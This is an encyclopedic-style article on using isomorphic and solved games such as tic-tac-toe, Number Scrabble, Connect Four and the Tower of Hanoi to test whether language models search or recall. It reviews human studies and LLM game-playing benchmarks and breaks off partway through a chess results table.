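# Isomorphic and small solved games as a test of general search in language models

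## Solved games, disguised games and what they can show about search

Two games are isomorphic when they have the same positions, moves and outcomes under different descriptions. The usual example is tic-tac-toe and Number Scrabble, in which two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9 and the first to hold three numbers that sum to 15 wins. Every game of Number Scrabble matches a game of tic-tac-toe move for move, even though Number Scrabble has no board or lines.

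Such pairs help researchers find out how a player chooses its moves. A player who works out each move from the rules should play both games about equally well, apart from any difficulty in reading the new rules, while one who relies on remembered tic-tac-toe positions should do worse at the number game. Researchers now use the same test on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write their answers one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, note that tic-tac-toe and Nim, a game of taking objects from piles, probably appear often in that text, with examples of good and bad play from many positions. A good move at tic-tac-toe therefore doesn't show whether the model calculated it or remembered it.

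Small games also let researchers grade every move. A computer can find all the best moves in any tic-tac-toe position, so nobody has to judge whether a move looks sensible.

### Game trees, minimax and solved games

A game tree starts from the opening position, branches once for every legal move, and continues until every branch reaches a finished game. In tic-tac-toe, the first player has nine moves and the second has eight replies to each. A map of the game by Dubberly gives a total of 986,410 boards if players fill in the grid in every possible order and carry on after a win. Merging identical boards reached by different routes leaves 6,046, and removing those on which someone played on after a win leaves 5,478.

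Minimax is a rule for working out what a position is worth. Call the players Max and Min, and score a finished game +1 if Max has won, −1 if Min has won and 0 for a draw. When it is Max's turn, the position is worth as much as the best of the positions that Max can move to. When it is Min's turn, it is worth as little as the worst of them for Max. Starting from the finished games and working backwards, these two steps give every position a value. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, fold the two steps into one equation by always taking the viewpoint of the player to move. Without their terms for discounting and for rewards along the way, it reads:

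V(s) = max over legal moves a of −V(f(s, a))

Here s is a position, f(s, a) is the position after move a, and V is the value of a position for the player to move. The minus sign is there because the turn passes to the opponent, whose gain is the mover's loss.

A game is solved if its outcome under perfect play is known. In the strongest sense, the outcome is known from every position, including those reached only through bad play. Tic-tac-toe is solved in this sense, and perfect play ends in a draw. *Research Re* (2024), a work on minimax algorithms, gives tic-tac-toe as an example of a game whose tree is small enough to search to the end, and names chess, checkers and Othello as games whose trees are too big. Programs for the larger games usually search a limited number of moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions they reach.

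Connect Four lies in between. Players drop discs into an upright grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. The game has 4,531,985,219,092 positions, according to *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 CONNECTFOUR on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025). Böck's program first generated all the positions that can arise after each move, up to the full board of 42 discs, and then worked backwards from the full boards. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. If no move does, the position is drawn if at least one move leads to a draw, and otherwise it is lost. The whole computation took 47 hours on one processor core and produced an 89.6-gigabyte table that gives the outcome of every position. The first player can win only by starting in the centre column, and against the longest resistance the win comes at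 move 41, counting both players' moves. Of the other six opening moves, two draw and four lose.

### Search, heuristics and recall

A player can find a minimax move without computing minimax, by using a heuristic or recall instead of search. Search means generating continuations, evaluating them and comparing the results. A heuristic is a rule that picks a move from features of the current position without examining continuations, such as "take the centre if it is free". Recall means playing from remembered positions, games or strategies. The boundaries are not always sharp, since "complete a line if you have two marks in it" is a heuristic by this definition, but a search one move deep would find the same move every time. The differences matter when a good move depends on what happens several moves later.

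A language model could search in writing or inside a forward pass, the single run of the network that produces one token. Many current models write a reasoning trace, the text they produce while working towards an answer, which can set out a candidate move, the reply, the resulting position and an assessment of it. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out. A written search can take more steps when a problem needs them, because each new forward pass can read what earlier ones wrote.

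Experiments need careful design to separate search from moves chosen in a single forward pass. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) compares how the language model Qwen3 plays tic-tac-toe and other games with its "thinking" mode on and off, under otherwise identical prompts. This is a clean comparison of the two modes, but turning thinking off does not confine the model to a single forward pass, because the shared instructions still allow it to reason step by step before giving its move. A reasoning trace is also imperfect evidence of search, since a model might list continuations to accompany a move it would have chosen anyway.

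To study the forward pass itself, researchers look at activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The standard tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the activations. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) used probes to test whether a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello also represented the state of the board. If a probe can read the board accurately, the network probably represents it. Search requires such a representation, but most heuristics do too, so a probe for the present board doesn't show whether the network looks ahead. Evidence of look-ahead would have to concern positions that have not yet arisen.

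### When two games are the same game

Riggins and McPherson (2021), in *Formal Game Grammar and Equivalence*, separate a game's underlying logic from its representation, the way it appears to the players. They call two games equivalent up to relabelling if their game trees have the same shape, the same choices at each point, the same pattern of distinct outcomes and the same probabilities for any chance events. The names of players, moves and positions may differ. Riggins and McPherson point out that this definition ignores which outcomes are good for whom. It treats a game and its misère version, in which the usual winner loses, as equivalent, although a sensible player would aim for opposite results in the two.

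A test of playing strength needs a stricter relation. Two games are isomorphic if someone can match their positions and their moves one to one so that the following all hold:

- The same player is to move in matching positions.
- A move is legal in one game exactly when its partner is legal in the other, and the two moves lead to matching positions.
- Play ends in matching positions with the same result, a win for the same player or a draw.

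Matching positions in two isomorphic games have the same minimax value, because matching finished positions have the same result and minimax computes every earlier value from the later ones in the same way. A best move in one game therefore corresponds to a best move in the other. A disguised version is an isomorphic game made by rewriting the description of a known one. Some papers call this an obfuscation.

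Riggins and McPherson also define a looser relation, agency equivalence, which holds between games that give players the same meaningful choices. Their example is a version of tic-tac-toe in which players must declare the end of each turn. This version is agency equivalent to the ordinary game but not isomorphic to it, because the declarations add steps to the game tree. Isomorphism is safer for comparing effort because it keeps the number of continuations equal.

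The proof that Number Scrabble is isomorphic to tic-tac-toe rests on a magic square, the same one that Riggins and McPherson use:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

The three rows, three columns and two diagonals of the 3×3 magic square each sum to 15, so every line in tic-tac-toe gives a winning triple in Number Scrabble. For the games to be equivalent, every winning triple must also be a line. We can check this by listing the triples of different numbers from 1 to 9 that sum to 15, in order of their smallest member.

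- If the smallest is 1, the other two sum to 14, which allows 5 + 9 and 6 + 8.
- If it is 2, they sum to 13, which allows 4 + 9, 5 + 8 and 6 + 7.
- If it is 3, they sum to 12, which allows 4 + 8 and 5 + 7.
- If it is 4, they sum to 11, which allows only 5 + 6.
- If it is 5 or more, the total is at least 5 + 6 + 7 = 18, which is too much.

That makes eight triples, which are the eight lines of the square. Claiming a number corresponds to marking the cell it occupies. Players alternate in both games, and any unclaimed number or unmarked cell is a legal move. A player holds three numbers that sum to 15 exactly when the matching cells contain a completed line. If all nine numbers are claimed and neither player has such a triple, both games are drawn. All three conditions hold, so the games are isomorphic.

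A game can also be isomorphic to itself in ways that move its positions around. A tic-tac-toe board has eight rotations and reflections, counting the one that leaves everything in place, and each maps lines to lines. Counting positions that differ only by one of these as the same reduces the 5,478 positions to 765. Number Scrabble has the same eight symmetries, but they are much harder to see. Half a turn of the board replaces each number n by 10 − n, so three numbers that total 15 still do, because 30 − 15 = 15. A quarter turn sends 2 to 6, 6 to 8, 8 to 4 and 4 back to 2, and few people would guess from the rules that this leaves the game unchanged. Turning the board is about the mildest disguise available, but it can still mislead a player who has memorised a position in only one orientation.

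### One position worked out in both forms

Suppose A holds 2 and 8, B holds 5, and B is to move. On the board, A has the top-left and bottom-right corners and B has the centre. Six numbers remain, so at most 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 orders of play are left, and forced replies rule out nearly all of them.

Suppose B takes 4, the bottom-left corner. B now threatens to win with 6, since 4 + 5 + 6 = 15, and A has no immediate win, so A must take 6. A then holds 2, 6 and 8 and threatens to win with either 7 (2 + 6 + 7) or 1 (6 + 8 + 1). This is a fork, a move that creates two winning threats at once. B can block only one of them and loses. On the board, A has three corners, with open lines along the top and down the right-hand side.

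If B instead takes 1, the middle of the right-hand side, B threatens 9 and A has to take it. A now threatens 4 (2 + 9 + 4), so B has to take it. That gives B a threat at 6 (4 + 5 + 6). A takes 6 and threatens 7, B takes 7 and threatens 3, and A takes 3. No numbers are left, and neither player has a triple. At every step, the player to move had only one move that did not lose at once.

The remaining moves need no new analysis, because reflecting the board in either diagonal leaves this position unchanged or only swaps A's two identical marks. These symmetries make 4 equivalent to 6, and 1 equivalent to 3, 7 and 9.

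| B takes | On the board | Play that follows | Value for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | bottom-left corner | A 6, threatening 7 and 1 | +1, A wins |
| 6 | top-right corner | A 4, threatening 9 and 3 | +1, A wins |
| 1 | right edge | A 9, B 4, A 6, B 7, A 3 | 0, draw |
| 3 | bottom edge | A 7, B 6, A 4, B 9, A 1 | 0, draw |
| 7 | top edge | A 3, B 4, A 6, B 1, A 9 | 0, draw |
| 9 | left edge | A 1, B 6, A 4, B 3, A 7 | 0, draw |

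B wants the smallest value for A, so the position is worth 0 and B should take any of the four edges. Preferring corners to edges is sound in many positions but loses here. A player who already knows the position does not need the table, because many guides to the game recommend an edge as a special case when the opponent holds opposite corners and the player holds the centre.

### What each kind of player should do when the game is disguised

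A language model might play tic-tac-toe well for any of three reasons, and each leads to a different expectation about how it will play the number version. It may run a general search, taking in whatever rules it is given and looking through continuations. It may rely on remembered boards of Xs and Os, which would tie its skill to the game's surface form. Or it may translate the number version back into tic-tac-toe and then play from memory.

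| | Accuracy under disguise | Effort | Internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General search | About the same, apart from slips in reading the rules or adding | More work per step, but the same continuations; more for positions that need deeper look-ahead | Similar in matching positions, with signs of future positions that affect the move |
| Recall tied to the surface form | Clearly worse | No reason to rise with the depth a position needs | Different in the two games |
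| Translation, then recall | About the same if the model recognises the game, worse if it does not | An extra cost for translating, whatever the depth | Similar once translation is complete, without signs of future positions |

Accuracy separates the second account from the other two fairly well. Rada and Lisý argue that a model that relies on positions memorised in the original form should fail in an unfamiliar formulation, while a model that reasons about the current state should do almost as well. They also note that a model that recognises tic-tac-toe behind the numbers can go back to its memorised strategies. Equal accuracy on the two forms is therefore compatible with both search and translation.

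Rada and Lisý check how often a model's reasoning summaries name the hidden game. They argue that if faulty recall caused a model's mistakes, its play should get worse as recognition becomes rarer. This is a useful extra test, but as they acknowledge, the count gives only a lower bound on recognition, because a model may recognise a game without naming it. Recognition also does not exclude search, since a player can translate the game by drawing the magic square and then search through the moves on it.

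Rada and Lisý record the number of tokens a model writes per move, which is an obvious measure of effort but is hard to interpret. A longer trace in the number game could come from searching, translating or repeatedly checking sums. It is better to compare different positions under the same disguise. A model that searches has more to do when the outcome depends on a line six moves long than when it can win at once. If a model remembers the game instead, its effort should depend more on how common the position is.

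The most direct comparison is of a network's internal activity, because a researcher can give the same network matching positions in both forms. *MetaOthello* (2026) tests whether a network builds one shared internal board for Othello and Iago, a relabelled version that keeps the rules but changes which token stands for which square. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) makes a smaller change to tic-tac-toe, replacing X and O with random characters, and examines both the moves and the internal representations of models trained on the game.

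Shared activity of this kind would be evidence against recall tied to the surface form. It would not distinguish search from translation, since both would bring the two games to a common representation at some point. To distinguish them, a researcher would have to find representations of future moves in the activations. In the worked position, a model that rejects 4 because of the fork should represent A's reply at 6 somewhere before it answers. Activation patching could then test whether that representation influences the model's choice. The researcher would copy activations from a run in which A's reply would be harmless into the original run and see whether the choice changes accordingly.

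### Why accuracy alone does not settle it

Good play on a small game is weak evidence of search, partly because random moves often do well. In the worked position, a random move leads to a draw four times in six if A and B both play perfectly afterwards. On the empty board, every opening move leads to a draw. Rada and Lisý score per-move optimality, the share of a player's moves that minimax could also have chosen, and leave out positions where every move is equally good, such as the empty board. A player can still guess correctly in the remaining positions.

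A language model could also play perfect tic-tac-toe entirely from memory. A table of the game's 5,478 positions, or 765 with symmetries removed, is tiny for modern software, and even Böck's table of outcomes for all Connect Four positions fits on an ordinary hard drive. This does not show that any language model has stored such a table, but it means nobody can infer search from perfect tic-tac-toe by arguing that the game is too big to remember.

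Rules can also replace search. In 1972 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described a tic-tac-toe program that went down a fixed list and made the first move available: win, block, make a fork, block a fork, take the centre, and so on down to an empty edge. A player who follows the list, with its special cases for blocking forks, never loses. In Nim, as Rada and Lisý note, a player can calculate the best move from the pile sizes without looking at any continuations.

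Strong play in Connect Four may not require deep search during the game either, even though a player sometimes has to see far ahead. Boige and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the value of positions by having it play against itself, each time moving its estimate for a position towards the value implied by its estimates for the next positions. During play it looked a single move ahead, which in Connect Four means comparing at most seven positions. Measured against a perfect solver, this player remained competitive with players that used Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of moves from many simulated games. In effect, the trained estimates already included the consequences of long lines of play, so the player did not have to work through those lines during the game. Some tic-tac-toe networks have also been built without any search at all.

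A drop in accuracy under disguise is just as hard to interpret, because the disguise can make the steps of a search harder to carry out. A searcher has to generate legal moves, keep track of who holds what and notice when someone has won, and the number version makes the last of these much more laborious. To see A's fork on a board, a player glances along two sides. In numbers, the player has to add the pairs from 2, 6 and 8, subtract each sum from 15 to get 7, 5 and 1, and then remember that B already has the 5. One mistake can spoil the result. Suppose a searcher uses the same procedure in both forms to follow a line of six moves, and gets each step right 99% of the time in the familiar form but 95% of the time in the disguised one. It completes the line correctly about 94% of the time in the familiar form and 74% in the disguised one.

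Conventional game-playing programs have a similar problem. General game players must play a new game using only its rules, written in a logical language, and they often do so by search. *Behavioural equivalence of game descriptions* starts from the observation that the same game can be described in several ways in that language, and that the choice of description can dramatically affect how these programs behave. People also struggle with disguised tic-tac-toe, which doesn't show that they cannot look ahead.

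## How people play disguised versions of tic-tac-toe

Herbert Simon named Number Scrabble in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). He used its hidden link to tic-tac-toe to argue that much of the work of solving a problem can lie in finding a representation that makes the answer easy to see.

Two years earlier the psychologist John Michon had published another disguise, called JAM. Cut the Knot's *The Game of Jam* describes the board as a network of nine roads and eight cities. Players take turns choosing a road and try to take all the roads through one city. Each road corresponds to a square in tic-tac-toe and each city to a line, so three roads meet at every city. The road for the centre square passes through four cities, a corner road through three and a side road through two. JAM needs no arithmetic, and a player can count the cities on the map, but the map looks nothing like a grid.

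### Four versions of one game

In *The Interaction between Perceptual and Cognitive Processes* (1993), Jiajie Zhang, a psychologist at Ohio State University, used disguised versions of tic-tac-toe to find out how much a game's form affects the way people play it. Zhang compared four versions, each with nine items to choose from and eight winning sets of three.

| Version | Three choices win if | How a player finds a winning set |
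|---|---|---|
| Line | the circles lie on a straight line | by looking |
| Number | the numbers sum to 15 | by adding in the head |
| Shape | the three big circles contain a common small shape | by looking for shapes one after another |
| Color | the three big circles contain a small circle of the same colour | by looking, with the whole display in view at once |

The versions also differ in how easily players can see which items are most valuable. The centre belongs to four winning sets, each corner to three and each side to two. In the Line version, players can count the lines through a circle, and in the Shape and Color versions, the count equals the number of small objects inside the big circle. The Number version doesn't display this count, so players have to work it out. To find that 5 belongs to four sets, they have to notice that the other two numbers must sum to 10 and then list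 1 + 9, 2 + 8, 3 + 7 and 4 + 6. For 9, the other two must sum to 6, which allows only 1 + 5 and 2 + 4. This makes 9 one of the weakest numbers, although it looks like a quick way to reach 15.

Eighty students, 20 per version, each played against a computer that never lost. They knew that they could not win but that some strategy would always give them a draw, and they had up to 50 games to get ten draws in a row. The computer opened on a random corner or its equivalent, which is 2, 4, 6 or 8 in the number version. Zhang programmed it so that only one strategy worked: take 5, then any odd number, then block every threat. The second move is the choice B faces when A holds 2 and 8, where an even number loses to a fork.

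Players of the Line version did best, followed by players of the Color version. The Shape and Number versions were equally hard, even though Shape requires only looking and Number requires sums. First moves partly explain these results. A random player would take 5, which corresponds to the centre, in about one game in eight. Over their first ten games, players of the three visual versions chose its equivalent significantly more often than that, but players of the Number version did not, and they strongly preferred the numbers from 6 to 9 to those from 1 to 4. Players of the Shape and Color versions tended to pick the circles with the most objects. This helped them find the centre, but according to Zhang it then led them to take a corner on their second move, which lost.

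When players make their second move, two even and four odd numbers remain, so a random player should choose an even number one-third of the time. Zhang gives this figure as two-thirds. If Zhang used the printed figure in the statistical tests, the tests may have missed a preference for corners among players of the Line and Number versions.

In a second experiment, with 60 students, Zhang kept the four displays but changed how the computer played. It now opened on 5, and a player could draw only by choosing even numbers on the first two moves and then blocking. Suppose the player answers with 2 and the computer takes 8. If the player then takes 1, the computer takes 4 and threatens both 6 (5 + 4 + 6) and 3 (8 + 4 + 3). Taking 4 or 6 instead of 1 prevents this double threat. Players who liked circles with many lines or objects were now right to follow their preference.

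All 60 students reached ten draws in a row. The three visual versions did not differ significantly in difficulty. The Number version was the hardest, although students did not need significantly more games to reach ten straight draws in it than in the Shape version. The displays were as readable as before, so the order of difficulty must have changed because the computer played differently, which changed the positions students faced and the shortcuts that worked in them.

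Zhang took the second experiment as evidence that familiarity with ordinary tic-tac-toe was not a major cause of the Line version's advantage, since the Shape and Color versions were now just as easy. But with 15 students per version and a task that everyone solved within a few games, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Zhang's 1997 article, *The Nature of External Representations in Problem Solving*, reported a clearer order of difficulty for the same strategy. *Isomorphic Representations Lead to the Discovery of Different Forms* (Zhang, Johnson and Wang, 1998) summarises the result: the Number version was harder than the Color version, which was harder than the Line version. Zhang, Johnson and Wang attribute this order to players' preferences and to how well players could see that all the corners were equivalent. Even so, the difference between the Line and Color versions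 undermines the earlier argument about familiarity, which relied on their being equally easy.

Zhang also asked whether the students planned. In the 1993 paper, a mental plan is a sequence of future actions that a player works out in the head, which is close to search. A situational strategy is a response prompted by the present display or a known fact, which is close to a heuristic. Zhang concluded that students relied mainly on situational strategies. The evidence is indirect because it comes from the moves students preferred, not from a record of their thinking. A student could have tried to look ahead, lost track of the sums and settled for a large number. Zhang also asked whether people avoid planning by choice or because working memory cannot support it, but these experiments do not answer that question.

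### The same score from different knowledge

Zhang and colleagues then examined what successful players had learned. They had 90 students play two of the Line, Number and Color versions, one after the other, again against a computer that opened on the centre. Students played each version until they drew ten games in a row and wrote down the strategies they had discovered.

Students could reach the target either by learning that any corner worked for the first two moves, or by finding one successful sequence, such as 2 and then 4, and repeating it ten times. The researchers called a strategy "fixed" if all ten draws followed the same sequence and the student's notes showed no sign that they knew about the symmetry. Significantly more students had fixed strategies in the Number version than in the Line or Color version.

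Counting draws would not have shown this difference, because a player could draw ten games in a row without mastering the game, by remembering a single line of play against an opponent who allowed the repetition. A tester could expose such a player by rotating the position or having the opponent vary its replies. This is one reason to grade language models on many positions and not only on games from the usual start.

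### Monsters, globes and the cost of a legal move

Research on the Tower of Hanoi, a one-player puzzle, shows in more detail how a disguise can interfere with planning. The puzzle has three pegs and, in its small form, three discs of different sizes. The solver moves one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Psychologists have rewritten it as stories about three monsters holding globes of different sizes. In a "Monster Move" problem the monsters pass the globes around, and in a "Monster Change" problem they change the globes' sizes.

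| | Discs and pegs | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A move | put a disc on another peg | pass a globe to another monster | change a globe's size |
| Which of two may move | the smaller of two discs on a peg | the larger of two globes that one monster holds | of two equal globes, the one that the larger monster holds |
| Forbidden result | a disc on top of a smaller one | a globe with a monster that already holds a larger one | a globe the same size as a larger monster's globe |

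Each puzzle has the same 27 positions, since each of three objects can be in any of three places or have any of three sizes. The moves between positions also match. Yet John Hayes and Simon found in the 1970s that people took about twice as long to solve Change problems as Move problems. Kenneth Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tested more versions in *Why Are Some Problems Hard?* (1985) and found that the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, which was the original with discs and pegs. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, review these results and offer a model to explain them.

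The 1985 experiments suggested that the ratios come from how hard it is to check whether a move is legal. The number of available moves and the length of the shortest solution cannot explain them, because both are the same in every version. When the researchers briefly showed people a single move and asked whether the rules allowed it, people took longer to answer if they had to imagine more objects. Comparing two globes held by the same monster was fairly quick, but comparing globes held by different monsters took longer because people had to keep one of them in memory. In a Change problem, they also had to imagine the globe at its new size before comparing it.

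These delays were too small to account for the differences in total time. In every version, people began with a long exploratory phase, in which they moved slowly and ended up as far from the goal as when they started. Then they moved quickly and almost without error to the solution, usually within the last minute or so. The harder versions took longer because the exploratory phase was longer, while the final run took about the same time in all of them.

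The timing of moves in the final run suggested that people were planning two moves at a time. On problems with a five-move solution, they tended to pause, make two moves, pause again and make the last three. For example, to give the medium globe to a monster that already holds the large one, the solver first has to plan to move the large globe away. Kotovsky and Kushmerick argue that people could not plan even such a pair during the exploratory phase, because remembering and applying the rules used up their working memory. Practice made the rules easier to apply and freed enough memory for them to start planning.

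Kotovsky and Kushmerick's computer model has a working memory with room for about five items. The rules for a legal destination take up four items in the Move problem and five in the Change problem, so in the Change problem one rule can fill the memory before the model has represented a single globe. When the model breaks a rule, it has some chance of learning to store that rule as one item. When the memory load exceeds the limit, the model quickly becomes likely to lose its goals, rules and imagined globes. This plausibly explains how a small extra load per step can cause a large delay. However, the model's fit to human behaviour does not independently confirm this explanation, because Kotovsky and Kushmerick used human data to set the memory loads and chose the limit of five to suit the results.

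They also mention a rival explanation by the psychologist John Anderson. He proposes that people weigh the effort of planning through subgoals against the effort of making whichever move seems to bring them closer to the goal, and choose accordingly. People would then skip planning in a hard version because it isn't worth the effort, rather than because it is nearly impossible. Under both explanations, the same person could plan in one version and not in another.

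If the burden on memory causes the difficulty, a display that reduces it should help. *Thinking With a Mouse* reports that people who could manipulate a Monster Change problem directly on a screen solved it in half the time taken by people who worked on the same abstract puzzle with pencil and paper. The paper attributes the gain to people's attunement to the constraints of their environment, so the result does not show that memory is the cause.

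### Whether practice carries over

People only partly transfer what they learn from one disguised version of tic-tac-toe to another, although a player who had learned the abstract game should be able to use that knowledge in any version. Zhang and colleagues compared students who played a version first with students who played it after another one. Students needed fewer games to get ten draws in a row in the Color version after playing the Number version, but more games in the Line version after playing the Color version. The other four combinations showed no significant effect, and prior practice never significantly changed how soon students got their first draw.

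The researchers suggest that students carried their style of play from one version to the next. Students who had learned one fixed sequence in the Number version looked for another in the Color version and reached ten draws sooner by repeating it. Students who had learned a more general strategy in the Color version kept varying their moves in the Line version and took longer. The counts of fixed strategies differed in the direction expected under this explanation, but the differences were not significant.

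Transfer was also slow between versions of the Tower of Hanoi. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), people practised a Move problem and then solved a Change problem several times. The practice did not help on the first attempt and clearly helped only on the third. This may be because people have to master the new rules before they can apply what they learned under the old ones.

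The subject of the story also affects how well people do. *What's the Problem?* compared the standard puzzle with a familiar story about exchanging clothes and an unfamiliar one about a tea ceremony, with equivalent rules in all three. People did equally well on the standard puzzle and the clothes story but worse on the tea ceremony, especially when the display required them to remember more. Practice on the tea ceremony did not help them with later versions.

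### A fairer test of search

People who can plan may stop doing so when each step takes a lot of effort, so a fair test has to measure how hard it is to read a position separately from how the player chooses a move. A researcher could adapt the legality judgements from the 1985 experiments and, before asking a language model to move in Number Scrabble, ask it which numbers would complete a triple for each player. Wrong answers would show that the model has trouble with the representation, whatever procedure it then uses to choose a move.

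The researcher could also give the model the eight winning triples, so that it no longer has to add, though the game would still look unfamiliar. If the model then played as well as it does at tic-tac-toe, arithmetic would be a likely cause of the original gap. It could still be translating the game into tic-tac-toe and recalling the moves, since the list could help it recognise tic-tac-toe. If the gap remained even though the model could identify every threat, the gap would more likely come from how it chooses moves.

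When Zhang changed the computer's opening, three versions became easy because the change rewarded the moves that players already preferred. A test with only such positions would overstate a model's ability to look ahead, so a test should also include positions in which the attractive move loses.

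## Language models that played chess well and tic-tac-toe badly

In 2023, people testing language models on board games found that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues whatever text it receives, played respectable chess when they gave it the moves so far in standard notation. Informal estimates put it at about 1,750 to 1,800 Elo, the level of a good club player, although it made some illegal moves. Yet better-known models of the same period, including GPT-4, kept losing at tic-tac-toe, which many children learn to draw every time.

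This looks like evidence that the models relied on what they had read and did not search. Its strength depends on the tests, which differed in the opponents, the way the board was shown and what the model was allowed to write.

### Losing to minimax and to random play

In *Testing spatial reasoning of Large Language Models*, Liga and Pasetto (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 play tic-tac-toe against a minimax program. Four other models they tried could not follow the instructions. They numbered the squares from 1 to 9, gave each model a list of the eight winning lines, and asked it to list after every move the squares each player held and the lines each could still complete. The program moved first, but the second player can still draw with correct play. The models lost 11 of the 12 games, and Claude 2 drew the other. On a 5×5 grid, where a player needs five in a row and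 the defender has more time to block, GPT-4 drew two games and the models lost the other ten.

The lists of open lines were often wrong. On the small grid, between 29% and 54% of the lines that GPT-4 listed as open to itself were open, depending on the game. Claude 2 lost the game in which its lists were most accurate. Liga and Pasetto expected models with better lists to survive longer and found no sign of this, though 12 games on each grid were too few to show a link unless it was strong.

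Carvalho, Knap and Pollice (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Beyond Textual Understanding with ChildPlay*, chose a much weaker opponent, which picked its legal moves at random. The model always moved first, saw a board drawn in text characters and had to answer with nothing but the numbers for its move. An illegal move lost the game. They repeated the games at four temperatures, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. These are the best win rates for each model:

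| Model | Tic-tac-toe | Connect Four (7×7 board) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 77% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 80% |

A minimax player won 996 of 1,000 tic-tac-toe games against the same opponent and drew the other four. If both players choose legal squares at random, the first player wins about 58% of the time. GPT-3.5 therefore did worse than random legal play, partly because it kept choosing squares in the middle row that were already full. GPT-4o's win rate also depended heavily on temperature, rising from 50% at temperature 0, where its play was deterministic, to 92% at 0.5.

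The Connect Four results look better but are even weaker evidence of search. Suppose a player ignores the opponent and drops every disc in the centre column. The player makes four in a row there if the random opponent misses that column three times running, which happens with probability (6/7)³, or 63%. If the opponent blocks early, the 7×7 board still leaves room to start again above the block, which adds about 17 percentage points. This player wins about 80% of games, the same as the best models in the table. Carvalho and colleagues found that the models preferred the middle column and sometimes chose it when it was full.

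The models gave advice on playing well when Carvalho and colleagues asked for it. GPT-4o, for example, recommended taking the centre, blocking any two in a row and building forks. But in play, the models missed winning moves and necessary blocks. They had learned what good play looks like but could not apply it, at least when they had to answer at once.

### A tournament in three formats

*Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions* (Topsakal, Edell and Harper, 2024) reports on 2,310 games of tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Gomoku, which is five in a row on a 15×15 board. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, played one another and a random player. Each prompt gave the position as a list of the coordinates each side had taken, a grid drawn in letters, or an image, and allowed only a move in reply. After an illegal move, the software prompted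 the player again with an explanation of the mistake. It disqualified players that made too many illegal moves.

The models played 210 games of tic-tac-toe against each other using coordinate lists. Only 21 ended in a draw and one in a disqualification. In each of the other 188 games, the loser must have made at least one losing mistake. Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 89% of its games when it moved first and 17% when it moved second, including games against the random player.

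Topsakal and colleagues also counted how often a model missed an immediate win or failed to block one by its opponent. With coordinate lists, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed a win on 9% of its valid moves and a block on 20%. In Connect Four, too, models generally missed more blocks than wins. A search two moves deep finds both, because it tries each move and checks whether the opponent can then win. A model that reliably carried out even this short search would probably not have missed so many.

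### Informal games against o1

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, trained to write a reasoning trace before it answers. The evidence on how o1 played tic-tac-toe is informal. One user reported beating it repeatedly with the same fork in a single conversation. When the user urged it to try something new, o1 seemed to vary its moves at random, and some of its new attempts were symmetric with ones that had already failed. When it finally defended well, the user made another fork instead of blocking, and o1 conceded even though it could have won on its next move.

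Other users got similar results, though one got a draw after asking for optimal play. In one such trial, a later model, o3-mini, failed to recognize that it had lost, but it anticipated and prevented the fork when set to think harder. These reports cover only a few games with different prompts, and earlier defeats in the conversation may also have led o1 to keep playing badly. Still, the reports suggest that written reasoning did not immediately fix language models' weakness at tic-tac-toe.

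### The argument from documentation

The argument has a negative part and a positive part. The negative part runs as follows:

1. If a model used one search procedure for every game, it should play best where the search is easiest.
2. Tic-tac-toe ends within nine moves, whereas nobody can search chess to the end.
3. Such a model should therefore make fewer serious mistakes at tic-tac-toe than at chess.
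4. Models often lost at tic-tac-toe while playing chess at club level.
5. So they did not use one search procedure for both.

Chess players have recorded millions of games in a compact notation, and OpenAI researchers reported in 2023 that the company's training data included chess games, all from players rated 1,800 or higher. People write a great deal about tic-tac-toe but seldom record whole games between good players. The models seemed to play better when there was more recorded play to learn from, as we would expect if they relied on recall or on patterns learned from those records rather than on general search.

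A model that plays chess well and tic-tac-toe badly may lack a general ability to search but still search in chess, relying on poor heuristics in tic-tac-toe. It may also fail to read the tic-tac-toe board. Playing chess well does not establish that a model searches, since a network that Google DeepMind researchers trained to imitate a chess engine's judgements played very strongly without search.

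Steps 3 and 4 are weaker than they look because the two games are held to different standards. "Club level" compares a chess player with other people, who make many mistakes that an engine would punish, whereas losing at tic-tac-toe means falling short of perfect play. This difference matters less when a model misses an immediate win or block, which most adults would see.

More seriously, the contrast combines results from different models. A text-completion model given a record of the game played the impressive chess, while chat models given instructions and a board lost at tic-tac-toe. Step 5 is about a single model playing both games, so it needs evidence from the same models under similar conditions.

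### How well the chat models played chess

Most chat models also played chess badly. In an informal 2024 test, almost every model lost heavily to the chess engine Stockfish on its easiest setting, with the exception of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The tester later got other models to play decently by changing their prompts and training them further. He also found that giving the models a list of legal moves made them play worse.

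In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues tested more than 50 models against a player that chose legal moves at random. Each model played 30 games as Black and had to deliver checkmate to win. On each turn it could request the current board, request the legal moves or make a move, but it didn't see earlier moves. It lost the game if it repeatedly failed to choose a valid action.

The results divided sharply between reasoning models and the rest. These are averages over 15 reasoning models and 29 others:

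| | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
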